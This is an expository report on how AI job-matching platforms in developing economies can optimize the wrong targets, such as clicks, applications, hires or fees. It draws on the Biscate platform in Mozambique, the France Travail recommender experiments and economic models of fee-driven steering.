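# Objective misspecification in AI matching platforms for informal labor markets

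## Informal labor markets, matching platforms and the meaning of a misspecified objective

A matching platform is a digital service that helps workers and employers or clients find each other. In developing economies, such platforms serve day laborers, domestic workers, drivers, tradespeople and young people looking for a first job. Their operators increasingly use artificial intelligence to decide which worker a client sees first or which job a worker hears about. This software needs a target that a computer can count, and clicks, applications, hires and fees are much easier to count than whether a plumber ended the month better off. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the target and what the platform's designers or users want. When it occurs, increasing the measured quantity can leave people no better off, or worse off.

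### Informal work and how people find it

Informal work, such as cleaning houses for cash, is paid work without a registered contract, social insurance or effective protection under labor law. WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Informal Economy* explains that the internationally agreed definition excludes illegal work, so drug dealing does not count.

*The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026), using figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), put 57.9% of employed people in informal employment in 2025, up slightly from 57.4% ten years earlier. In *Strengthening the Foundations*, the ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo (2026), gave the number as 2.1 billion people. The share is 8.1% in Northern America and Europe, 51.2% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 85.6% in Southern Asia and 87.6% in sub-Saharan Africa.

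People mostly find work through people they know. Carranza and McKenzie (2023), in *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries*, gathered surveys from seven countries that had asked employed workers, both formal and informal, how they got their jobs. The share who found work through friends and relatives ranged from 29% in Albania to 71% in Morocco. Most of the others had asked an employer directly. In the surveys that counted the internet separately, it accounted for at most 5% of jobs, though some of the surveys date from around 2010 and the share has probably grown.

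Day laborers often look for work on a street corner instead. In Delhi they gather at a *labour chowk*, a roadside square where contractors and householders come to hire for the day. The Wire's *Life in and Around Delhi's Oldest Labour Chowk* reports that workers arrive as early as 7 am, and that anyone still waiting at 11 will probably go home without work. A man hired before 10 earned 400 rupees for the day; by afternoon the rate was 200 to 250. At sunset almost two-thirds of the crowd had found no work. These corners mainly supply small building sites. According to an article from Ritimo, large sites recruit through chains of subcontractors, who act as brokers between the construction company and the laborer.

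### Why search is costly, and when it is not the main problem

Searching for work takes time and bus fare. Franklin (2018), in *Location, search costs and youth unemployment*, gave randomly chosen unemployed young people in urban Ethiopia a transport subsidy, and they searched more and were more likely to find good, permanent jobs. Carranza and McKenzie reviewed this and similar experiments for VoxDev, a site on development economics, and judged the gains real but short-lived. Part of the burden of searching is psychological. Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, studied a job matching platform where some jobseekers missed valuable vacancies, seemingly because they found it hard to start an application.

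Clients have a different problem, which is that they cannot tell a good electrician from a bad one by appearance. Certificates would help, but *Barriers to Search and Hiring in Urban Labour Markets* (Caria, Orkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that systems for issuing them are often weak in poorer countries. So clients rely on recommendations. *Study of the Biscate Jobs Platform in Mozambique* (Ricaldi, Ramirez Mata and Martins) describes the effects in the market for household repairs: clients who find a satisfactory worker keep using them and recommend them to relatives, newcomers struggle to get a first job, and some clients give up and do the work themselves.

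Carranza and McKenzie think the largest problem in these markets is often a shortage of jobs, especially good ones, rather than poor matching. In one survey of employers in Jordan, only 6% of vacancies took more than two weeks to fill, and in Sri Lanka only 12% of very small firms said it was hard to find the right person for routine physical work. Where work is scarce and employers hire quickly anyway, a platform's ranking algorithm may have little effect on how much work is available but a large effect on who gets it.

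### Three kinds of platform

Job boards list vacancies or workers and let the two sides choose each other. Their operators typically earn money from advertising, subscriptions, or fees per listing or contact, and they mostly record searches, clicks and applications.

On-demand services for rides, deliveries or cleaning themselves assign each job to a worker. Their algorithms match, route, price, rate and monitor the work, according to *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a report on India's gig economy. The company therefore knows details such as how long each job took and what it paid, but much less about what the worker spent on fuel, what risks they took or what other work they turned down.

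Employer-paid recruiters screen candidates and commonly collect a fee for each placement, meaning a match recorded as a hire or a started job, whatever happens afterwards. If a new cashier quits in the second week, the placement still counts unless the contract with the employer covers early departures.

Real companies mix these models. Biscate, a Mozambican platform with an unusually well-documented history, is closest to a job board, except that clients browse for workers, who wait to hear from them.

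### One match on Biscate

The start-up UX Information Technologies launched Biscate (Portuguese for "odd job") in 2016, in a country where more than 90% of workers are informal, according to Fundación Capital's *Use of Business Intelligence for Informal Workers*. Until then, tradespeople usually advertised through signs in the street and word of mouth.

A plumber in Maputo with a basic phone can register on the matching platform by dialing a short code and answering text menus, which work without an internet connection. He enters his name, gender, trade, location, education and experience, according to GSMA's *Biscate* (2018), a case study by the mobile operators' trade association. A client with a smartphone or computer then searches by trade, place and rating. Since early 2018, the software has listed workers with better reviews first. The client picks a worker and receives that worker's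 contact details by text message.

At that point the automatic record stops. The client and the plumber may agree on a price, or the plumber may not pick up. If he does the job, the client pays him directly rather than through Biscate. The platform collects more data only if the client returns to rate the work's quality, price and time. GSMA says in a footnote that a rating guarantees that a job took place and that the worker was paid. Ratings were therefore the best evidence Biscate had of completed work, but Ricaldi and colleagues found that only 359 of the 32,511 workers on the platform had one in February 2020. About 15% had a written comment.

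A ranking by reviews therefore had almost no data to use. Workers with at least one comment had received an average of 13 requests each, against one for workers without. Ricaldi and colleagues note that this does not prove that comments bring in work, since people who do more jobs also collect more comments. Both could easily be true, in which case an early review would move a worker up the list, bring in more clients and produce more reviews, whether or not he was better at the job. According to Fundación Capital, the team behind the platform later found inequities in how it distributed job opportunities and redesigned the matching algorithms.

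Even a simple count of registered workers overstated how many were available through Biscate, which at first had 68,000 registrations. When the World Bank's survey team began telephoning a sample of them in 2017, it learned that many were inactive or had signed up without knowing what the service was for, and that clients were reaching people who did not answer or could not do the job. UX asked everyone registered to confirm that they wanted to stay, and about 23,000 did.

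### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is the quantity that engineers design an algorithm, or managers direct a firm, to maximize. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure, as hires may stand in for welfare. Every platform relies on proxies, which is not wrong in itself, but reasonable proxies can give conflicting results for the same workers.

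Whether workers on Biscate seemed better or worse off over time depends on the measure used. To learn what workers earned, Ricaldi and colleagues had to telephone them, once around the time they joined and again some months later. Among those who had done at least one job in the week before the call, the average number of jobs fell by 11% between the two surveys. Average monthly profit rose by 74%, from 2,789 to 4,847 meticais. But average hours rose from 10.7 to 36, so profit divided by hours fell by nearly half, from about 261 meticais an hour to 135.

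None of these changes can safely be attributed to Biscate. The study had no control group, its questions covered work from any source, and only 116 of the 862 workers were active in both surveys, so the averages largely compare different people. A randomized study, *The gendered impact of digital jobs platforms*, found no statistically significant effect on the main employment outcomes of Mozambican technical-college graduates as a whole. Platform data alone could not have shown whether there was an effect. *Improving matching of clients and workers on an online platform* (McKenzie and Piza, 2025), a registered trial of AI matching on a Mozambican platform of the same type, has the same limit because its main outcomes range from information requests to work contracts and do not include earnings.

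A proxy that describes something well can fail once somebody starts to maximize it. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Part of the reason is plain arithmetic. Suppose a worker's score on the proxy is P = W + E, where W is the welfare a match would produce and E is everything else that moves the score, such as a flattering photograph or a lucky first review. If W and E are independent and follow bell curves, then a match whose score is some distance above average has an expected welfare above average by only a fraction of that distance:

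Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(E))

The fraction is one half if the two parts have equal variance, and one fifth if E has four times the variance of W. The algorithm still picks better matches than chance would, but the score overstates the improvement, increasingly so as the selection gets more extreme.

This case is mild compared with one in which E rises when W falls, where choosing the highest scores can do harm. Contact requests on Biscate, of which GSMA counted 83,000 by July 2017, before the clean-up of the worker list, illustrate how this can happen. If a plumber never answers his phone, the client has to request another number. The second request doubles the recorded activity even though the client's leak hasn't been fixed.

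People also change what they do when a number starts to matter. Carranza and McKenzie write that governments often judge job training by how many people finish a course, because that number is visible and the number who get lasting jobs they would not otherwise have found is not. This can lead governments to rely on public training agencies with few links to the firms that might hire their graduates.

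### Where the gap comes from

Platforms can miss their users' interests for three separate reasons, and a cure for one leaves the others in place.

The algorithm may predict the wrong quantity. A model trained on past clicks estimates which plumber a client is likely to click on, and one trained on past hires estimates who is likely to be hired. Neither estimate measures what the match is worth. Better targets are possible, and Bied and Caillou (2026) report that rankings built on a model of jobseekers' welfare substantially outperformed existing approaches.

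The firm's revenue may not track its users' gains. Biscate started out free or nearly free to use, and UX sold advertising, data analysis and access to its database of workers. By 2022, according to civictech.africa's *Biscate*, it charged workers a small fee to register and clients a higher price for contact requests. A client who has to try three plumbers therefore pays UX more than one who finds the right plumber at once. Nothing suggests that UX exploited this, and a platform that annoys its clients will eventually lose them. But even a perfect prediction of welfare would not remove the incentive to make poor matches, because the firm would still have to choose to act on the prediction.

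Finally, what helps one user can harm others. Recommending the best-reviewed electrician in Maputo helps a single client, but if fifty clients get the same recommendation on the same morning, most of them wait while other electricians sit idle. Biscate's developers encountered a similar problem. In April 2020 they were testing an algorithm that would match clients only with workers who had said they were available, because the top-ranked workers often might not be. When jobs are scarce, promoting one worker also hurts others, because moving one painter up the list moves another down and may not change the total amount of painting.

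### Worker welfare and employer welfare

Worker welfare is what a worker gains from using the platform: pay, hours, safety, stability and fit, less the time and money spent searching and the value of the next best option. A cleaner who gives up a regular household for a slightly better-paid job through an app gains only the difference between the two, although the platform will count the whole job as a benefit it created. Employer welfare is the value of the work done, less wages, fees and the time and money spent screening and replacing workers, including the hours a household client spends chasing someone who never turns up.

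A worker who takes a job at wage w gains w + a − s − o, where a is the value to the worker of everything else about the job, s is the cost of searching, and o is the value of the next best option. The employer gains v − w − f − k, where v is the value of the work to the employer, f is the fee the employer pays, and k is the cost of screening and replacement. The sum of the two gains is v + a − s − o − f − k, which does not include the wage.

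Some improvements help both sides. A shorter search lowers s and probably k, and a better fit can raise both a and v. But a rise in w that leaves the rest unchanged reduces the employer's gain by the same amount. An objective that adds the two gains together therefore gives the same total whether the Delhi laborer gets 400 rupees for a day's work or 200, provided he gets hired. The contractor who waits until the afternoon and hires at the lower rate gains the 200 rupees that the laborer loses. The two sides' interests can also differ over a worker's age. In IDR's *No shade, no security*, a mason in his late fifties says he reaches his Delhi chowk by 6:30 each morning and rarely gets picked until the younger men have gone. An algorithm that learned from those contractors' choices would put him at the bottom of the list, which might suit the contractors.

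## What a job recommender predicts and what a job is worth to a worker

Software can pick up habits like those contractors' from records of past choices. A recommender system scores jobs for each worker, or workers for each employer, and shows those with the highest scores. Engineers build one from a log of what the platform showed to whom and what each person did next. They pick one event in the log, such as a click, an application or a hire, and label every pairing of a worker and a vacancy 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They fit a model to predict this label from details such as the worker's trade and experience and the job's pay and location. When a jobseeker opens the app, the model scores the open vacancies and the app shows the top ten or so.

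The idea of a good match enters mainly through that label, and more data won't change what the label measures.

### The targets in use

*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical choice by LinkedIn's engineers, who label each member-job pair 1 if the member applied for the job and 0 otherwise. Training penalizes the model more the further its prediction is from the label. If a member did apply, the penalty is 0.11 for a prediction of 90% and 2.30 for a prediction of 10%, so the model's estimates move toward what people did. The engineers preferred applications to clicks because people usually weigh their qualifications and career plans before applying, while a click may show only initial interest. However, applications are 16 times rarer than clicks or skips.

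In a live test, the new system raised applications across the site by 1.5%, but that figure does not show whether the extra applications led to jobs. LinkedIn uses a target closer to getting a job in a product for paying subscribers, where the model learns from whether recruiters respond after someone applies. In that product, positive responses rose by 2.4% and rejections fell by 5.5%.

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists what other job recommenders predict or learn from. CareerBuilder's predicts applications, Indeed's predicts clicks and applications, and one tested at the Swedish public employment service learned from clicks. Systems tested at the Danish, Dutch and French services used hires, but they recommended occupations or firms instead of particular vacancies. In India, the job app apna has more than 22 million active users, and its "Impression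 to Lead" model predicts "user conversion" from past interactions with jobs, according to the company's *Deploying our first data science model for job feed at scale*. A platform or government office already records each of these events.

### A score built from worker welfare

Bied and colleagues also worked out what a system should predict if its purpose is to make the jobseeker better off. Their starting point is that a vacancy is a lottery ticket. Let p be the chance that the employer hires a worker who applies, U what the job would be worth to workers like her, and t her personal taste for it, which she knows and the platform does not. Applying costs her c, in time or bus fare, and a rejection costs her R, in discouragement. V is the value of staying unemployed and looking further. With everything on one scale, applying gains her on average

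p(U + t − V) − (1 − p)R − c

She applies if this is above zero, which happens when U + t is greater than

V + [c + (1 − p)R] / p

This threshold is her reservation utility, a broader version of the reservation wage, which is the lowest wage at which a jobseeker would accept a job. The threshold rises steeply as the chance of success falls. If one application in 50 succeeds, a worker will on average make 50 applications and receive 49 rejections for each job she gets, and the job has to be good enough to make up for all of them.

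The surplus, D, is U minus the reservation utility. A worker applies when D + t is positive, and her expected gain is then p(D + t). The platform can't observe t, but Bied and colleagues assume that tastes follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The chance that she applies is then

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

(The letter a here has nothing to do with the non-wage value of a job in the earlier formulas.) The average of D + t, counting zero for workers who don't apply, is log(1 + exp(D)), which is the same as −log(1 − a). Multiplying by the chance of success gives the value of showing her the vacancy:

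welfare score = p × [−log(1 − a)]

This score is useful because the platform can compute it without measuring how much anyone likes a job. It needs only two predictions, the chance that a worker applies and the chance that an application succeeds, and it can train both on ordinary records. In the model, ranking jobs by this score gives each worker the best possible list of any given length, because replacing a listed job with an unlisted one that scores higher would always raise her expected gain.

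### Three jobs in three different orders

An invented example has three vacancies. Job A is night-shift packing at a warehouse that badly needs workers, job B is in a hotel kitchen, and job C is at the front desk of a bank.

| | Chance of applying (a) | Chance of a hire after applying (p) | Chance of a hire (p × a) | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Job B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
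| Job C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

A system trained on applications ranks the bank job first, while one trained on hires ranks the warehouse job first. The hotel kitchen job has the highest welfare score, by a narrow margin.

Suppose the platform shows a vacancy of each kind to 1,000 similar workers. The bank jobs attract 600 applications and produce 12 hires, so 588 people have spent their time and bus fare on a rejection. An application shows that a worker thought the job worth a try, but not how likely the worker was to get it, so a system that counts applications will keep sending people to popular jobs that most of them won't get.

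The warehouse jobs produce the most hires, 30 against 25 for the hotel kitchens. But only a tenth of workers were willing to apply for them, which suggests that most of those who did only slightly preferred applying to not applying. In the model, a worker who gets a warehouse job gains 1.05 units on average after the costs of applying, and one who gets a kitchen job gains 1.39. The warehouse jobs therefore produce a smaller total gain, about 32 units against 35, which a count of hires misses because it treats the two jobs as equally good for the workers who get them.

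Clicks are an even weaker measure of what a job is worth to a worker. A click takes almost no effort, and she often makes it before reading the full description. It also depends on where the job appears. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that people are more likely to click on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones are lower down. A model trained on clicks without correcting for position will therefore partly learn how the previous system ordered the list.

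### Two experiments in France

Bied and colleagues tested their reasoning with France Travail, the French public employment service, beginning with two systems. U-rec compares each vacancy with the jobseeker's stated criteria, using weights based on the service's own. Vadore.0 is a neural network trained on hires. For each person who found work, it learns to score the job they took above jobs they did not take.

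The two systems rank vacancies very differently. Bied and colleagues compared them for 60,299 jobseekers in transport and logistics, with 18,873 vacancies open. For the median jobseeker, Vadore.0's top vacancy ranked 381st by fit with their stated criteria, and the vacancy that best fitted those criteria ranked 3,093rd by predicted hiring.

Computer scientists usually judge job recommenders by how often the job a person took appears among the top recommendations. The neural network's top 100 included that job about 57.5% of the time, compared with about 5% for a ranking with U-rec's fixed weights.

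The difference was much smaller among actual jobseekers. In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 people in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 opened a list of ten vacancies. Each list came from one of five systems, chosen at random: U-rec, Vadore.0 or one of three blends. Participants clicked on about 4% of U-rec's vacancies, and Vadore.0's click rate was only 0.46 percentage points higher. The largest increase over U-rec, 0.64 points, came from a blend that kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring prospects and sorted those by stated criteria. That blend also got the highest ratings, but they were only 0.24 points above U-rec's, which were a little over 4 out of 10. Applications hardly differed between systems, and only three people got a job that the experiment had recommended.

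The team built new systems for a second experiment in June 2023, which had 30,973 participants. One, called Application, predicts applications. Vadore.2 still predicts hires, but it takes the Application score and the stated criteria as extra inputs. The team also tested XGBoost, which predicts hires like Vadore.0 but with a different machine-learning method, and a blend of Vadore.2 and U-rec. Compared with U-rec, Vadore.2 raised clicks by 1.17 percentage points and applications by 0.29 points, while Application raised them by 1.28 and 0.38 points. Vadore.0 did not significantly raise applications.

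The researchers then estimated a and p for every recommended vacancy and computed the average welfare score of each system's lists. They compared these lists with the ones that would have had the highest estimated scores, given the vacancies open at the time.

| System | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire after applying | Welfare score (× 10,000) | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
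| U-rec | 0.25% | 0.43% | 0.32 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 0.49% | 1.14% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Vadore.0 | 0.44% | 1.38% | 0.85 | 63% |
| Blend of Vadore.2 and U-rec | 0.55% | 1.54% | 0.99 | 73% |
| Application | 0.68% | 1.36% | 1.12 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 1.22 | 91% |
| Best possible lists | 0.66% | 1.94% | 1.35 | 100% |

By this measure Vadore.2's lists were worth 3.8 times as much to jobseekers as U-rec's, and Application's 3.5 times as much. (For the chance of applying, the paper's main text says that Application improved on U-rec by a factor of 1.7. The appendix figures, used here, give 2.7, and 1.7 is the increase on top of the baseline.)

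### How far the target mattered

In theory, clicks, applications and hires are all wrong targets, but the damage in France was modest, mainly because participants applied to only about 0.6% of their recommendations. The welfare score equals the chance of a hire, p × a, multiplied by −log(1 − a)/a, where a is the chance that the worker applies and p is the chance that an application leads to a hire. The factor −log(1 − a)/a is 1.005 when workers apply to 1% of the jobs they see, and even closer to 1 when they apply to fewer. Ranking by a good prediction of hires therefore gives almost the same list as ranking by welfare, provided the prediction covers both the worker's decision to apply and the employer's decision to hire.

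Predicting well was the harder part. Vadore.0 and Vadore.2 both aim at hires, but Vadore.0 reached 63% of the best possible score and Vadore.2 reached 91%. Most of that gain seems to have come from giving the model better information about what people want. Application, whose target looks worse in theory, beat both systems trained on hires alone. One likely reason is that applications are much more plentiful than hires. The French data contained 207,544 applications and only 8,830 hires over five weeks of 2019.

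U-rec's poor performance should not count as evidence against asking workers what they want, because its weights favor occupation and skills, at 33% each. Distance gets 10%, meeting the jobseeker's reservation wage less than 7%, and the duration and type of contract 0.3%. When the team instead estimated weights from actual applications in transport and logistics, distance was about as important as occupation.

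The ranking of the systems is less certain than the arithmetic. The second experiment produced 1,752 applications and roughly one hire per 10,000 recommendations, or about 30 hires. When Bied and colleagues estimated the chance of a hire after applying, only Vadore.2's score was a statistically significant predictor, and Application's score was the strongest predictor of applications. The measure used to rank the systems therefore relies largely on the scores of the two systems that ranked first and second. The team fitted the measure on half of the participants and evaluated the systems on the other half, which guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this dependence. In the raw counts, Vadore.2's recommendations led to no more hires than U-rec's. The blend's led to roughly three times as many, but with so few hires this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

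The experiments also had no control group, so they compare systems with one another but can't show whether any of them work better than searching unaided. The participants were registered jobseekers in one French region who chose to open an email. The welfare score leaves out what employers gain and ignores competition between workers for the same job. Bied and colleagues mention optimal transport, a method for spreading recommendations across vacancies, as a possible correction.

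### Inferring wants from behavior

Kleinberg and colleagues call the general difficulty an inversion problem. It arises when the real goal depends on something in people's minds, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgment, but the data contain only what people did. Their example is a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and had been limiting himself by buying small bags. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders large bags. Its predictions of what he will eat are excellent, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

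They argue that more data doesn't help, because it doesn't explain how wants turn into behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by three of the same researchers, uses a mathematical model to show that more engagement can make users happier or unhappier, depending on how the content changes. In the model, a platform can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit.

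Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower than posts by friends of the user's own group, although users who were asked said they valued both about equally. The feature that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is because people choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts more or less automatically, so the feed learned from less deliberate behavior.

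The French model gives a stronger reason to doubt behavioral data in one respect, because it shows that ranking jobs by applications is wrong even when jobseekers know their chances and apply exactly when applying is worthwhile. LinkedIn's choice of applications over clicks fits an idea that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss, which is to give deliberate acts more weight than automatic ones, though they warn that this reduces the bias without removing it. Choosing applications over clicks also doesn't supply the missing p.

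If some jobseekers find it hard to start an application, as Vyborny and colleagues suggest, a recommender will treat the missing applications as a lack of interest and stop showing them jobs they would have valued.

### Where the formula breaks down in informal work

The welfare score can't be calculated without job applications, and some platforms have none. Biscate records clients' choices, so a model of those choices estimates what clients want. The data don't show whether a plumber would have preferred a different job.

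It also needs records of hires. The French team could supplement the employment service's records with declarations that employers file when they hire someone. Nobody files a declaration for a day of bricklaying, and Biscate had little data besides its few ratings. Vahan, an Indian AI recruiter for blue-collar jobs, counts its placements, according to *How AI Is Solving India's Blue-Collar Hiring Crisis*, a page from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Such a recruiter could estimate p, at least for the employers it works with.

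The platform's formula also assumes that workers know their chances. In the French data, people applied more often where the predicted chance of a hire was higher, which suggests that they had some sense of it. A first-time jobseeker answering adverts from strangers may have a much weaker sense. Suppose workers believe that one application in ten for job B succeeds, when the truth is one in twenty, and that applying and being rejected together leave a worker worse off by 0.05 on the scale of the score. Half of them still apply, but at the true odds many of those applications are not worth making. The true value of showing them job B falls from 0.035 to 0.022, well below that of job A. The formula still gives 0.035, because it assumes that workers apply only when a job is worth the trouble.

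Inaccurate descriptions have a similar effect. A household may advertise for a cleaner but also want a cook and a nanny for the same money, and the worker finds out after she has started. If she stays, the loss is p × a multiplied by the size of the exaggeration. An exaggeration of only 0.12, less than a tenth of what a successful applicant for job B expects to gain, would put B behind an honestly described job A. A welfare formula that uses false adverts will reward the employers who write them. Ranking by applications or hires has the same weakness, so this is no reason to go back to it.

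About half of the French participants in the first experiment were receiving unemployment benefits and could afford to be selective. A day laborer with no savings has a low reservation utility and may apply for nearly any job. Applications then contain little information about which jobs are better, and the formula becomes sensitive to small changes in the estimated chance of applying. Raising that estimate from 95% to 98% increases the score by 30%, and few platforms could reliably measure a difference of three percentage points.

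High application rates also remove the main reason the gap was small in France. If applying takes one tap and workers accept half of what they see, the factor separating welfare from hires is 1.39 instead of 1.005. Bied and colleagues warn that a ranking by applications may do much worse where recommendations strongly affect what people apply for. The model also assumes that all jobs end at the same rate, which is unlikely to hold when some last an afternoon and others a year.

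Platforms can fix some of this at modest cost. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they wanted, then using the answers to learn how the plentiful behavioral data relate to those wants. A platform in Maputo or Delhi could phone a few hundred workers after a job to ask what it paid, whether it matched the description and whether they would take it again. The model could then learn which kinds of advert attract applications that workers later regret.

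## How fees shape what a platform shows

Even if a platform learned which jobs workers regret, it might keep showing those jobs because they could bring in the most money. A platform collects its fee when a particular event happens, such as an employer posting an advert or a worker starting a job. This gives its owners a financial reason to prefer rankings that produce more of that event, however well the software predicts what workers want.

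### What platforms charge for

Seven kinds of charge are common, and many platforms combine several.

| Charge | Who usually pays | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| Paid listing | Employer | More adverts, filled or not |
| Fee per click or applicant | Employer | More clicks or applications, suitable or not |
| Fee per hire | Employer | More hires, above all in jobs with high fees |
| Commission on earnings | Worker, client or both | More paid work going through the platform |
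| Subscription | Either side | Subscribers who keep renewing |
| Boosted post or profile | Whoever wants to be seen | More competition for the top places |
| Charge per lead or application | Worker | More attempts to get work, successful or not |

The side that pays a fee may pass some of it on to the other. An employer who owes 2,000 rupees for each hire can offer a lower wage, and a cleaner who pays a commission can raise her price. The side that finds it harder to go elsewhere bears more of the cost. Where many laborers compete for a few jobs, much of the employer's fee may come out of wages, unless a minimum wage prevents it.

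In India, apna sells employers credits, which they spend on Classic, Premium or Super Premium job posts, on unlocking workers' profiles and on an AI calling agent, according to apna's *What are the credits?* The cheapest paid post costs about 699 rupees, according to *How to Post a Job on Apna in 7 Easy Steps?*, on the blog of Internshala, a rival job site. A platform that charges per post earns the same amount whether or not anyone takes the job, although an employer who never fills a vacancy will probably stop buying posts.

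Indeed, an international job site, bills employers for the clicks or started applications that their paid posts received in the previous month. An employer billed for started applications can owe money for one that the jobseeker never finished. Indeed's recommender predicts almost the same events that the company bills for, so better predictions can raise its revenue without leading to more hires.

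Workers pay 5% to 40% of their earnings in commissions or fees, depending on the platform and sector, according to the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2025), which draws on ILO reports. *Alguém se meteu no meio* ("Someone came in between"), a study of four platforms for domestic work (Fragale Filho and dos Santos Lima, 2024), reports that domestic workers in Brazil earn an average of 876 reais a month. Charges in the ITUC's range would take between 44 and 350 reais of that. A commission gives the platform a stake in what workers earn, but the platform's income also rises when they work longer hours for less per hour.

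Tradespeople on Brazil's GetNinjas buy packs of virtual coins and spend them to unlock the contact details of clients who have posted a request nearby. They then negotiate the price directly with the client. The platform is paid before any work begins. If five painters unlock a request that needs one, four of them pay without getting the job, and the platform earns as much from each of them as from the one who is hired.

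A platform that charges a subscription earns more the longer people stay subscribed. Jobseekers may cancel if they get no replies, but they may also cancel if they find permanent jobs. The platform could therefore earn the most from jobseekers who keep getting encouraging replies but never get hired.

### Ranking by expected fee

A fee can change a ranking even when every prediction is correct. In an invented example, a platform charges employers for each hire and can put one of two jobs at the top of a worker's list. Each job's value to the worker is how much better it is for her than her next best option.

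| | Fee per hire | Chance of a hire | Value to the worker | Platform's expected fee | Worker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 2,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Job Y | 500 | 20% | 1,500 | 100 | 300 |

A platform that ranks by expected fee shows X first, although Y is three times as good for the worker. Suppose 1,000 workers each apply only for the top job, and both jobs have enough vacancies. Putting X first instead of Y earns the platform 100,000 rupees more and costs the workers 200,000 rupees.

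The platform could give some weight to workers' gains by counting each rupee of gain as m rupees of revenue. X then scores 200 + 100m and Y scores 100 + 300m, so Y comes first only if m is above one half. A simpler correction is to charge the same fee for both jobs, which makes the expected fee proportional to the chance of a hire and puts Y first. Leaving the fee out of the ranking would also work, but the platform would give up revenue each time.

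An employer's willingness to pay for a hire depends on what is left after wages, so a high fee can reflect low pay. Suppose a packer's work is worth 15,000 rupees a month at each of two warehouses, and one pays 12,000 while the other pays 10,000. The second has 2,000 rupees more to spare each month and can pay the platform a larger fee, even though it offers the worse job. Low pay will put off some applicants, which limits this effect, though less so where people are desperate for work. High fees can also have innocent explanations, such as a job that needs rare skills and takes longer to fill.

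Boosted posts work similarly, because the platform sells the position itself. In *Monetizing Steering*, Bar Isaac and Shelegia model an online marketplace that can either place products by algorithm or auction off the best positions. Neither method is always better for consumers. Even when the platform's preferred algorithm picks the cheapest offer, prices may be high because sellers have to recover their fees. On a job platform, employers could recover the cost of a boost by paying lower wages.

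### Who pays, and when misdirection is profitable

Economists call a market two-sided when a platform has to attract two groups that each join to reach the other. Rochet and Tirole's *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) is a founding paper on the subject. In these markets, both the size of a charge and how the platform splits it between the two groups matter.

Suppose a platform charges 100 rupees per match and shifts 10 rupees of that fee from workers to employers. If 1% of employers leave and 5% more workers join, the number of possible pairings rises by about 4%. The platform still earns 100 rupees per match, so the change is profitable. Shifting more of the fee keeps raising profit until the percentage lost on one side equals the percentage gained on the other.

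That reasoning assumes matches increase in proportion to both groups. If fifty laborers are already competing for each job, 5% more laborers will add almost no matches, while losing 1% of employers will reduce matches by about 1%. The platform then does better by charging workers. A firm that maximizes revenue may have the strongest incentive to charge workers where jobs are scarcest, as long as the workers can find the money.

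A platform also has to decide how honestly to direct its users. Hagiu and Jullien's *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011) analyzes when a firm that helps shoppers find stores would make them search more than they want to. One motive is that diverted shoppers can bring in more revenue per visit, although some will be annoyed and visit less. The other is to influence what stores do, including the prices they set. *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, by the same economists, finds that a firm is more likely to make the search worse when it earns more from a lesser-known store than from a popular one.

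Job X is like that lesser-known store. Showing it first brings the platform 200 rupees per visit instead of 100, so the platform earns more as long as it keeps more than half of its visits. Workers still gain 100 from X on average and can't see that they would have gained 300 from Y, so they have a reason to leave only if they know of somewhere better. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) also study a monopolist and identify conditions under which its personalized recommendations lead people to make purchases that reduce overall welfare.

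Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, show that the incentive weakens when users pay for access. Suppose each worker in the example also pays 150 rupees per visit, which the platform loses if she leaves. Putting X first now brings in 350 rupees per visit and putting Y first brings in 250, so putting X first is more profitable only if it reduces visits by less than 29%.

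This result is awkward for labor markets because workers would have to pay the fee that makes a platform more honest toward them. LinkedIn fits the pattern, since its product for paying subscribers has a target closer to what jobseekers want than its general recommender does. But one company's engineering choices are weak evidence. The models also concern shoppers, who lose a few minutes when they are sent to the wrong store, whereas a laborer sent to the wrong building site can lose a day's pay.

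### Evidence that platforms can steer

Fees can do much damage through rankings only if users pay attention to what platforms recommend. Barach, Golden and Horton (2020) tested whether users do in *Steering in online markets*, a study of an online labor market where clients hire freelancers. The platform offered some clients a money-back guarantee on selected freelancers, and the researchers compared these clients' choices with those of clients who got no offer.

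The guarantee strongly steered clients toward the selected freelancers but did not increase total sales, so it mainly changed who got the work. Clients took the guarantee as a sign that the platform knew these freelancers were better. Fear of losing their money had not been holding them back. In a follow-up experiment, the platform only recommended the freelancers it would have guaranteed, and this steered clients just as effectively.

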